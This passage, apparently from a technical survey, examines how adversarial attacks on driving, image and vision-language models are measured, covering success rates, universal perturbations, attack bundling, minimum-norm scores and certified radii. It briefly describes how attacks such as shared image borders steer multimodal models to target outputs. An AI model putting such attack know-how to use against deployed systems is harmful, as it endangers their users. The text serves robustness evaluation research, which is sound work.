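The curves cross between 14° and 21°. Over that range, DeepBillboard's success rate falls by 3.2 percentage points, so very few of its errors are that size, while Perturbation Attack's rate falls by 30.3 points. The DeepBillboard paper's threshold of 16.24° lies within this range. At that threshold, DeepBillboard's success rate must be between 45.6% and 48.8%, and Perturbation Attack's between 24.3% and 54.6%. Either attack could be ahead, so an evaluator using the paper's criterion of one metre in 0.2 seconds would need the per-frame errors to rank them.

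DeepBillboard's mean error varied more from video to video than Perturbation Attack's, which explains some of the difference. DeepBillboard had mean errors of 35.4° on the video with a red light and 26.1° on one where the car follows a blue car, compared with 21.2° and 14.5° for Perturbation Attack. On two other videos, where the car stops for a black car and a gray one, DeepBillboard's mean errors were only 5.47° and 5.88°, less than half of Perturbation Attack's.

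On CILR the curves cross earlier. Perturbation Attack leads by 82.0% to 66.1% at 3.5°, but DeepBillboard leads at the other three thresholds and on mean error.

### Errors in the wrong direction

On MotionTransformer, DeepManeuver has the lowest mean steering error of the six attacks, 0.61°, compared with 1.10° for FGSM. Yet DeepManeuver has a higher success rate than FGSM at all four thresholds, including 27.9% against 9.89% at 3.5° and 5.34% against zero at 28°. If all the errors were to the right, these results would be impossible, or at least very hard to produce, because FGSM would have to make up the difference with errors below 3.5°.

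Errors to the left cancel errors to the right in DeepManeuver's mean. The attack moved the steering left on average in four of the seven videos, by up to 4.16°, while FGSM did so in only one, by 0.08°.

The success rates show how much cancellation there must have been. By the same method as before, DeepManeuver's errors to the right contribute at least

3.5 × 0.279 + 10.5 × 0.112 + 7 × 0.0832 + 7 × 0.0534 = 3.11°

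to the average over all frames. For the signed mean to come out at 0.61°, the errors to the left must contribute at least 2.50°. DeepManeuver's mean absolute error is therefore at least 5.6°, about nine times the mean in the table.

The same calculation gives at least 2.04° of error to the left for DeepBillboard, 0.55° for Perturbation Attack and 0.24° for UniEqual. It gives no minimum for UniAda or FGSM, but UniAda probably pushed some frames to the left too, because its minimum of 3.42° to the right assumes that every error was as small as its success rates allow.

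Much of UniAda's advantage over DeepManeuver on this model probably comes from shifting the steering the wrong way in fewer frames. Their signed means differ by 2.93°, but their success rates are within six percentage points at 3.5° and almost identical at 21° and 28°. An attacker who needs the car to turn right would still prefer UniAda. If a swerve in either direction is a concern, the published figures don't show which attack is worse, and DeepManeuver's mean absolute error could well be higher.

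Zhang and colleagues explain the errors to the left by saying that DeepBillboard updates its perturbation according to the absolute steering error, ignoring its sign, and that DeepManeuver was built for tests inside a simulator. If they are right, the signed mean partly measures how well these attacks suit a task they were not designed for.

The speed results contain a similar case. FGSM changed MotionTransformer's speed by −0.41 km/h on average, slowing the car slightly instead of speeding it up. But it raised the speed by more than 4.6 km/h on 16.8% of frames. Such cases would be easy to recognise if papers reported the mean absolute error and the success rate in each direction alongside the signed mean.

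### What the authors concede, and how the car would drive

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UniAda needs access to the model's internals, that their results on real videos come from a single model, and that they explored only some of the possible settings. They still expect their conclusions to hold generally for other driving data and models. That seems plausible for the comparison on CILRS, since UniAda's lead is large and fairly consistent. It is more doubtful for steering on MotionTransformer, because removing two of the seven videos would nearly halve UniAda's mean.

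All these figures also come from recorded videos. If an attack turns the steering 20° to the right, the next frame still shows the road as if the car had stayed on course. If the model were steering the car, it might correct the drift, or the unfamiliar view might make its next prediction worse.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same prediction error on recorded data can drive very differently. They also found that results on recorded data predict driving performance better when the data and the measure are suitably chosen.

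Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a driving model on longer and more complex simulated routes. They correlated several measures of error on recorded data with a driving score that combines how much of the route the car completes with a penalty for infractions. Two of the measures use thresholds. Counting the frames on which the model picks the wrong steering class (left, straight or right) gave a correlation of only 0.22, while counting the frames on which the error exceeds 10% of the correct angle gave 0.56. A measure that gives more weight to errors on frames where the model is uncertain had the highest correlation, 0.69.

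These correlations compare models driving without an attack, so they are indirect evidence about attacks. But they suggest that replacing a mean with a success rate won't by itself make results on recorded frames a good guide to crashes. *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, tests attacks more directly, on driving agents controlling a car in CARLA. It uses blur from sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the camera image, and digitally added ghost objects.

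## How widely an attack works

UniAda adds the same perturbation to every frame of a video, while FGSM computes a new one for each frame. A success rate of 80% would therefore mean something different for each attack. Readers may take a high success rate as support for any of four claims, each of which needs a separate test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The attack can find a fresh perturbation for most inputs | Run the attack separately on each input and count the successes |
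| One perturbation works on most inputs in a set | Add the same perturbation to every input in the set and count |
| The perturbation works on new inputs | Fit it to some inputs, freeze it and count successes on others |
| The perturbation works on other models | Fit it using one model, freeze it and count successes on another |

*BackWeak* (2025) uses "universality" for success across inputs and "transferability" for success across models.

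With a perfect search, an attack that computes a new perturbation for each input would never do worse than one that shares a perturbation of the same size across all inputs, because it could always reuse the shared one. But on the driving model CILRS, the per-frame Perturbation Attack changed the steering angle by more than 3.5° on 86.2% of frames, while UniAda, which uses a shared perturbation, did so on 96.3%. On some frames, therefore, the per-frame search missed a perturbation that works.

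### Universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one faint pattern could change a classifier's label for most natural images. They call a perturbation r universal if it meets two conditions:

size of r ≤ ε,

probability that label(x + r) ≠ label(x) ≥ 1 − t.

Here x is a random image from some distribution, and t is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. (The paper writes ξ for ε and δ for t, so its δ is not an error threshold.) Nobody can test every natural image, so in practice evaluators estimate the probability with the fooling rate:

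fooling rate = (number of inputs with label(xᵢ + r) ≠ label(xᵢ)) / n.

The perturbation has no subscript because it is the same for every input.

The algorithm finds r by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current r fails to fool the model on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to r, and shrinks the result to fit the budget. It stops once the fooling rate on these images passes a target, so that rate partly reflects the stopping rule.

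For regression, Zhang and colleagues replace the change of label with an error above the success threshold:

|f(x + r) − f(x)| > δ for most x in X, where the size of r is at most ε.

In their study, X is the set of frames in one driving video. Whether an attack is universal therefore depends on δ, ε and X. If "most" means more than half, UniAda's average results on CILRS pass the test at a threshold of 21° (76.5% of frames) and fail it at 28° (45.4%). The idea also applies outside driving. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), lists depth estimation as one application.

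It is also unclear how many inputs count as "most". Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, note that no natural cut-off separates universal perturbations from the rest. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) applies the term "universal" to a single perturbation that made a detector accept about 35% of AI-generated images as real. That is well short of most, but it might be enough for someone flooding a website with fakes. The detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, was still 0.923 under this attack. A different detection threshold might therefore have caught many of the fakes it missed.

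If the attacker wants one particular label, the success rate also depends on whether it includes images that already had that label. Park and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all images that end up with the target label. With ten equally common classes, a perturbation that does nothing scores about 10%. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, leave out images of the target class, which removes most of this baseline. Their attacks had an average success rate of 79.4% on seven networks, and 2.8% after the paper's defensive training.

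The perturbation may also have to meet constraints other than the budget. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested universal perturbations on models that recognise people's activities from changes in Wi-Fi signals. At the same budget, requiring the perturbation to be physically realistic cut the success rate from 72.3% to 20.5% on one benchmark and from 59.1% to 30.3% on another.

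### New inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted their perturbations to 10,000 training images from ImageNet and tested them on 50,000 others. For the network ResNet-152, with pixel changes of at most 10 out of 255, the fooling rate was 85.4% on the fitting images and 84.0% on the new ones. Across six networks and two norms, the rate on new images was never more than 2.4 percentage points lower than on the fitting images. Even a perturbation fitted to 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the new images.

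When a perturbation is fitted to fewer images than in these results, testing it on held-out images can completely change the conclusion. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, gave each image in a batch a random target label out of 1,000, then searched for one perturbation that would produce all of them. For batches of up to about 160 images, it succeeded on every image. Because the targets were random, there was no common pattern to learn, so there is no reason to expect the same perturbation to send a new image to a chosen label. Fort's perturbations were larger than the usual budget of 8/255, and a search within that budget would probably fit fewer images. Still, 100% success on a few dozen fitting images is weak evidence that an attack works on others.

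In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap closes as the fitting set grows. They attacked image-describing models by adding the same six-pixel-wide border to every image. The border was meant to make the model produce a different target sentence for each category of image. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the target sentence exactly. The table gives success rates for two of their three models.

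| Images used for fitting | LLaVA, fitting images | LLaVA, new images | Qwen, fitting images | Qwen, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 53% | 98% | 63% |
| 30 | 93% | 58% | 92% | 85% |
| 40 | 93% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| 50 | 96% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The borders fitted to 10 and 20 images are the strongest against LLaVA when tested on the fitting images, but the two weakest on new images. Qwen's dip to 63% is probably noise from a small test set, since more fitting images should not make a perturbation generalise worse.

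In the same study's driving experiment, the success rate on a third model, InternVL3, fell from 100% on the fitting frames to 61% on the held-out ones. That test was fairly lenient, because each category consisted of ten similar frames from one continuous video, and the researchers used half for fitting and half for testing. To claim that a perturbation works on new drives, an evaluator has to hold out whole videos. UniAda's success rates come from the fitting frames, so they support only a claim about the videos used for fitting.

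*VisualJevBench* (2026) gives a more recent held-out success rate. It tested image manipulations such as distracting highlights, shape distortions, false visual evidence and added text. It froze these manipulations and then applied them to unseen images from the same scenarios, where they succeeded 33.15% of the time on average.

### Other models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each perturbation on the five networks it was not fitted to. The fooling rates ranged from 39.2% to 74.0% and averaged 52%, compared with 78% to 94% when the perturbations were tested on the networks they were fitted to. All four rates above 70% came from pairs of networks with similar designs (VGG-16 with VGG-19, and CaffeNet with VGG-F). Testing transfer only between similar networks will therefore overstate how widely an attack works.

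Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that their perturbations generalise very well across networks, while Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer much less well than ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, but Park and colleagues required the second model to choose the attacker's target label, which is much less likely to happen by accident. Park and colleagues also made a different comparison, between universal perturbations and ones made for each image.

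Their way of measuring transfer is worth copying. They counted only images on which the perturbation had already fooled the original model. If they had counted all images, a universal perturbation that fools 60% of them on the original model would be at a disadvantage against a per-image attack that fools all of them, and the rate on the second model would reflect both how well the attack transfers and how strong it was on the original model. The rate over all images is still the right measure for an attacker who has no access to the second model and wants to know how often the attack will work.

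### Two attacks at 50%

Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50% of inputs. An attacker who can use either one will succeed on only half the inputs if both attacks work on the same half, but on every input if they work on opposite halves.

*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) proposes attack bundling, which counts an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. In its example, one attack breaks only the first of two test images and another breaks only the second. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, so the common practice of quoting the highest single rate would give 50%, but the bundled rate is 100%. The gap can be much larger. If n attacks each break a different one of n images, every attack has a success rate of 1/n and the bundled rate is still 100%.

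Determining which case applies requires per-input records, because the published rates give only a range for the bundled rate. For two attacks with success rates p and q, the bundled rate lies between the larger of the two and p + q, or 100% if the sum is higher. Two attacks at 50% could give anything from 50% to 100%, and would give 75% if their successes were independent.

Bundling also works for regression. The evaluator takes the largest error that any attack caused on each input, then averages those errors or plots their success-rate curve. In the earlier ten-image steering example, attacks A and B both had a mean error of 10°. The bundle has an error of 10° on nine images and 91° on the tenth, so its mean error is 18.1°.

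The bundled rate measures the model's weakness rather than the strength of any one attack. It is only a lower limit on that weakness, because an attack outside the bundle might break additional inputs. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) shows images on which mixing rotation and shifting with small pixel changes makes a stronger attack than either kind of change alone. A bundle of the two separate attacks could miss those images.

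Goodfellow also lists cases in which bundling overstates what an attacker can do. Someone who doesn't know the input in advance, or has only a moment to act, may be unable to try several attacks. A service may ban accounts that appear to be experimenting. If the model's output is partly random, a perturbation that worked in a trial may fail when the attacker uses it, so he suggests choosing the one with the best average over repeated trials. Bundling ten universal perturbations likewise overstates what an attacker can do if they have to print a single pattern on a sticker, because it picks the best of the ten for each input.

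### Inputs that fall to every attack

In practice, similar attacks often break the same inputs. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest, so an input with a narrow gap between its top two scores needs only a small push. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, show that for small perturbations

smallest ε that changes the label ≈ gap / (how fast the attack closes the gap per unit of ε).

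If an attack reduces the gap by 0.1 per unit of ε, an image with a gap of 0.2 is misclassified once ε reaches 2, while one with a gap of 2 is classified correctly until ε reaches 20. Many images have small gaps, whatever the network or dataset. For most of the attacks that Cubuk and colleagues tried, the error due to the attack therefore grew roughly in proportion to ε when ε was small.

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) defines an input's attackability as the smallest perturbation that changes its label, which is dᵢ in the first section. It reports that different attack methods rank images by this size in almost the same order. Combining two close variants of one method should therefore add little, and running different kinds of attack is a better use of computing time.

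They call an image "universally attackable" if a small perturbation is enough on every model they consider. "Universally" here refers to one image across many models, not one perturbation across many images. They also trained a detector that identified such images better than the models' own confidence did. The gap in scores is therefore only part of the explanation, presumably because attacks close it faster on some images than on others.

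Some of these images are also hard to label. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) collected images that every tested model classified correctly before the attack and put in the same wrong class after it. One showed an ambulance, labelled "car", which the models classified as "truck" after the attack. Few people would call that mistake dangerous, but it adds as much to the success rate as classifying a pedestrian as a traffic cone.

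### Rates by group

An overall success rate of 50% could mean 50% in each of ten classes, or 100% in five classes and 0% in the other five. A defender would respond differently to these two cases, and an attacker who cares about one class needs that class's rate.

The 33.15% average in *VisualJevBench* covers rates from 20.63% for added text to 43.25% for manipulations that draw the model towards the wrong object. For those manipulations, the rate was 73.00% on CHOICE questions and 34.40% on BOX questions. In the Wi-Fi study, universal perturbations succeeded 44.7% of the time on one benchmark when the task was to recognise an activity and 0.4% of the time when it was to identify the person, so an average of the two rates would not describe either task.

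Video is the natural way to group driving data, because an attack tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring frames together. In *Semantic Router*, Li and colleagues found large differences between videos, which they attribute partly to lighting and backgrounds.

Breaking the success rate down by type of input also allows fairer comparisons between papers that use different test sets. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the same defence is more accurate on a test set with more robust images. Suppose one attack succeeds on 90% of straight roads and 40% of curves, and a second on 80% and 30%. If the first attack is tested on 20 straight roads and 80 curves, its overall rate is 50%. If the second is tested on 80 straight roads and 20 curves, its overall rate is 70%. The second attack's overall rate is 20 percentage points higher, although it succeeds less often on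 both kinds of road.

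## When attacks are scored by the size of the perturbation

For each input, the result of a minimum-norm attack is dᵢ, the size of the smallest perturbation found. This reverses the usual scale, so a smaller number means a stronger attack or a weaker model.

Attacks search for the smallest successful perturbation in different ways. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared size and a penalty that disappears once the model gives a wrong label. It repeats the search with several weights and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that starts from a different image, which the model already puts in another class, and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change to that of the original. The attack then follows the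 boundary between the classes to the point closest to the original. An evaluator can also run a fixed-budget attack at many budgets and record the smallest budget that works on each input.

A search can also end without finding a perturbation that causes a wrong label. The evaluator then has no size to record, and how they handle the missing value can determine which attack looks stronger.

### Averages that leave out the failures

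Suppose attack E breaks five inputs with perturbations of size 1, 1, 1, 5 and 7. Attack F needs perturbations of size 1.2 on the first three and fails on the other two, so it is worse than E on every input. But if the evaluator averages only the successes, F's mean is 1.2 and E's is 3, which makes F look two and a half times as strong as E.

Attacks tend to fail on the inputs that need large perturbations, so leaving out the failures removes what would have been the largest values from the mean. Improving F could therefore make it look weaker. If F also succeeded on the last two inputs, with perturbations of sizes 6 and 8, its mean would rise from 1.2 to 3.52.

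Published results contain similar cases. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, tested six attacks on an ImageNet classifier trained to resist one of them, FGSM. They averaged the L2 size over successes only but also gave the success rates. These are five of the results:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean size of successes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD₂ | 100% | 3.89 |
| I-FGSM | 97% | 29.94 |
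| C&W | 95% | 6.43 |
| sC&W | 75% | 6.22 |
| FGSM | 6% | 6.40 |

FGSM appears as strong as C&W when attacks are judged only by mean perturbation size, even though C&W succeeded on about sixteen times as many images. By the same measure, FGSM also appears nearly five times as strong as I-FGSM, its multi-step version.

The comparison of C&W with sC&W is harder to judge. The paper introduces sC&W, which makes the perturbation smooth wherever the image is smooth. The mean perturbation for sC&W is slightly smaller than for C&W, but sC&W broke 20 percentage points fewer images. If C&W broke every image that sC&W did, and the images only C&W broke needed perturbations larger than about 7.2 on average, then C&W used smaller perturbations than sC&W on the images both broke. Checking this requires the perturbation size for each image, not just the two averages.

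### Ways of counting the failures

The simplest remedy is to report the success rate beside the mean perturbation size of the successful attacks, as the table does. In the smoothness study, Zhang and colleagues leave failures out of the mean because "distortion makes no sense for a failure". These two numbers are enough to rank two attacks when one is better on both, as PGD₂ is here, but not when the attack with more successes also has the larger mean.

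Another option is to compare sizes only on inputs that both attacks break. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) did this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, where they limited how far an attack could change any single pixel value. The limit affected which images the attacks broke, so they used only images broken both with and without it to compare how different the altered images looked from the originals. For E and F, the means over the shared inputs are 1 and 1.2, which puts the attacks in the right order. But this method discards every input on which either attack fails, a practice that Dolan and Moré criticised in benchmarks of solvers. An attack that broke only the first input, at 0.9, would beat E.

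The median can include failures if the evaluator counts each one as an infinitely large perturbation. E then has a median of 1 and F a median of 1.2. This median is the budget at which the attack breaks half the inputs. Brendel and colleagues used it to score attacks that minimise the L0, L1 or L2 size of the perturbation (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). On a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist attacks, their L2 attack had a median of 1.15, against 3.24 for C&W.

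An attack that breaks fewer than half the inputs has no finite median perturbation size. In the same study's table for attacks aimed at a chosen label, SparseFool has no score on any model tested because it broke too few inputs. The median is also unaffected by how an attack does on the harder half of the inputs, so an attack that breaks 51% of the inputs can tie with one that breaks them all.

For L∞ attacks, Brendel and colleagues instead measured success at a fixed perturbation budget. They chose each budget so that the best attack reduced the model's accuracy to about 50%, where differences between attacks are easiest to see. This is sensible for comparing attacks, but the resulting accuracies aren't comparable between models, because the budgets ranged from 0.0006 to 0.33 in the tests where any wrong label counted.

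The robustness curve keeps the most information. An input on which the attack fails counts as correctly classified at every budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to make up a perturbation size for it.

| Budget | Inputs surviving E | Inputs surviving F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 40% |

E's curve is never above F's, so E is at least as strong at every budget. A capped mean, which counts each failure at the cap, works as a single-number summary here too. With a cap of 10, the mean is 3 for E and 4.72 for F. E has the lower mean for every cap above 1.

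### Distance from the best known curve

A large dᵢ can also result from a poor search. In the study by Shirian and colleagues, the attack APGD fooled one ImageNet model on 67.25% of images with the limit on each pixel value and 63.5% without it. The version without the limit could have used all the same perturbations, so its lower success rate came from a worse search. An evaluator would therefore want to know how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations that fool the model.

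Nobody knows those sizes, but Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, estimate them by pooling attacks. For each input, they take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found. These sizes form a best known robustness curve, and no single attack's curve can lie below it. They then score each attack by its "optimality":

optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best known curve).

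Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, and both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀ and 1 if it matches the smallest known perturbation size on every input. An attack's global optimality is its average score over several models.

Since the area under such a curve is a mean size, the formula has a simpler form. If the evaluator leaves out inputs that the model already misclassified, and counts failures and sizes above ε₀ as ε₀, then

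optimality = sum of (ε₀ − dᵢ) / sum of (ε₀ − best known dᵢ).

If E and F are the only attacks in the pool, all the best known sizes come from E, and ε₀ is 7. E scores 20/20 and F scores 17.4/20, or 0.87, which is high for an attack that fails on two inputs out of five. F loses no points for failing on the hardest input, because the best known size there is already ε₀, and it loses only 2 of the 20 points for failing on the next hardest.

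A single input determines ε₀, so an outlier can change the ranking. Suppose attack G breaks the five inputs with perturbations of size 2, 2, 2, 5 and 7. It scores 0.85, just behind F. If E and G had needed a perturbation of 70 on the last input instead of 7, G would score 0.99 and F only 0.76, although F's results are the same. The limited range of pixel values bounds the perturbation size, but one unusually robust image can still stretch the scale for all the others.

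The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack may make 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting the backward passes that compute gradients. For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest budget that works on each image, which puts them on the same scale as minimum-norm attacks. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

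| Attack | Norm | Success rate, any size | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | L0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| PGD-ℓ0 | L0 | 100% | 66.7% |
| PDPGD | L0 | 99.5% | 39.3% |
| APGD, original code | L1 | 100% | 90.9% |
| APGD, ART library | L1 | 98.8% | 25.6% |

The success rates are almost identical, but optimality ranges from 25.6% to 98.4%. With no limit on perturbation size, even a poor attack should eventually succeed, so this success rate is mainly a check that the code works.

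The two rows for APGD are versions of the same algorithm. The ART library runs it from five random starting points by default and the original code from one, so the ART version uses up its passes before trying smaller budgets. A model tested only with that version would look far more robust than it is. The original code isn't always the better choice. On ImageNet with the L2 norm, its optimality was 36.2%, against 95.9% for the AdvLib library's version, which optimises a different loss function. In their 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on a ready-made attack without validating it, especially where safety or regulation is at stake.

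### Combined attacks and rankings of defences

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so a combination should do better than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues built combinations using 17 defended models, repeatedly adding the run that gave the largest gain in average optimality per pass through the model. They then compared the combinations with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 other models. With 12,000 passes per image, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models for L1 perturbations, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞.

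At the single L∞ budget that AutoAttack normally uses, however, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average. This isn't surprising, because Scionis and colleagues chose their attacks to do well over the whole curve. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by joining results from ten budgets with straight lines, which could produce very small differences in optimality.

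A minimum-norm curve also lets an evaluator stop early. More searching can only lower a model's curve, because an attack keeps the smallest perturbation it has found. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the new defence is less robust at every budget and needs no further testing.

To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues take each image's largest dᵢ across the models, which gives the curve of an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's. This equals the ratio of their mean perturbation sizes, counting 0 for images that a model misclassifies before any attack. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a budget, but a few very robust images can raise the index.

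At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L∞ perturbations classifies 70.3% of images correctly, and one trained to resist L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations classifies 58.9% correctly. Yet the second model has a slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%, because it classifies more images correctly at larger budgets. Across the L2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking.

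Both scores depend on the pool. A new attack that finds smaller perturbations lowers the optimality of the existing ones, and a new defence can lower the index of every other model. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a defence that obscures its gradients may look stronger than it is.

### Average certified radius

An attack gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation that works, whereas a certified defence gives a lower limit, a radius within which no perturbation can change the model's output. Researchers have often summarised these radii by their average over the test set.

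Many certificates come from randomized smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives a noisy copy that label with probability p above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so it is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

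The evaluator can only estimate p, by classifying N noisy copies and calculating a value that p exceeds with high confidence, usually 99.9%. Even if all N copies get the same label, this value is only 0.001^(1/N), or about 93% for N = 100 and 99.993% for N = 100,000. With σ = 1, the largest possible radius is therefore 1.5 with 100 copies and 3.8 with 100,000. Large values of N require a lot of compute. According to *RRISE*, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

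The average certified radius gives misclassified inputs a radius of 0, so it avoids the bias that comes from dropping failures. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that it has a different bias. They compare two hypothetical classifiers on data with two equally common classes, using noise with σ = 1. One gives every input the same label, so it is right on half of them and noise never changes its answer. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

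| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking by average radius reverses twice, although neither classifier changes. More copies raise both averages, but at different rates. They raise the highest radius that the test can certify for the constant classifier, while for the other they bring the estimate of p closer to 90%, and its radius can never pass 1.28. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the higher average. With 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, even though it ignores its input and is wrong half the time.

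Sun and colleagues also prove that a constant classifier's average can exceed any number if N is large enough, but the average grows very slowly with N. In the two-class example, an average of 3 would require a radius of 6 on half the inputs, and so about 7 billion noisy copies of each.

The shape of Φ⁻¹ matters more at realistic values of N. When σ = 1 and N = 100,000, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 76% on a misclassified input gains only as much, because increases below 50% add nothing. The extra radius on an easy input is a real guarantee, and cutting errors on noisy copies from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 may be difficult. But a training method can increase the average radius by raising p on inputs that are already safe, at the expense of the rest.

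### Tests of the bias, and alternatives

Sun and colleagues tested whether this happens by designing a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. Partway through training, the method discards images that the model seldom classifies correctly under noise. It then shows the model images with large radii more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. The table compares the certified accuracy of three methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with at least the given radius.

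| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (noise only) | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method that neglects hard images has the highest average radius and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. Its average radius is effectively tied here with that of CAT-RS, the best earlier method. With σ = 1, the difference is clearer (0.844 against 0.815), and the method discarded 42% of the training images.

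This is good evidence that a high average can hide poor results on hard inputs. The paper's broader claim, that all current methods raise their average by doing worse on hard inputs, is a little too strong. On ImageNet with σ = 1, CAT-RS matched Gaussian training at radius 0, with an accuracy of 43.6%, and beat it at all seven larger radii reported. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

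They also examined 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods, published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported the average certified radius, and seven of those eight made their claim without being better at every radius.

Sun and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a curve of certified accuracy at each radius, taking the best result over all noise levels σ. The points on this curve can come from different models, so it shows what a training method can achieve at each radius, not how any single model would perform.

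If N may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. Readers can then work out certified accuracy for a test with a smaller N without running the model again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, N = 100 copies and 99% confidence requires p to be at least 81%. For their model, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images meet that condition, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

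One model is better than another for every N if, at every value of p from 50% to 100%, it has the larger share of inputs above p. Often neither model meets this condition. At all three noise levels tested, Gaussian training did best for values of p up to about 65%, while the new method led only at high values.

Certified accuracy does not rule out trivial classifiers either. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this metric because it penalises both wrong answers and abstentions. But if 80% of network traffic is harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless has a certified accuracy of 80% at every radius up to the maximum. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class would reveal this problem.

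A certified L2 radius is not directly comparable with an L∞ attack budget, because an attack that changes each of k features by up to ε can have an L2 size of up to ε√k. In the same study, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows maximum L2 sizes of 0.19 to 0.26, so certificates at radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not cover every attack within that budget.

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of Sun and colleagues, but the average certified radius is still in use. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats it as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy, and analyses how much certified accuracy falls when N is small. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses σ for each method by maximising the area under the certified accuracy curve. If the curve covers every radius, that area is the average certified radius, where a prediction counts as correct if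 it is within 10° of the true angle.

The regression study also reports the mean error of the predictions it can certify at each radius. At a radius of 0.25, its method has a mean error of 1.94°, but this covers only 5% of the data. The study reports this percentage, without which the mean error would be misleading, as would the mean perturbation size of successful attacks without the success rate.

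## Attacks on language and multimodal models

Most attacks on language models change the wording of a prompt, and such a change has no natural size comparable to the limit on pixel changes in an image attack. Evaluators usually limit the number of attempts instead, and they score the model's response. The success rate therefore depends on the judge, the cut-off score for success, and the number of attempts allowed per prompt.

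### From a judge score to a success rate

The attack success rate ASR(τ) is the share of judge scores that pass a cut-off τ. It is the same measure as SR(δ), with scores in place of errors. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reports ASR(τ) alongside the mean score.

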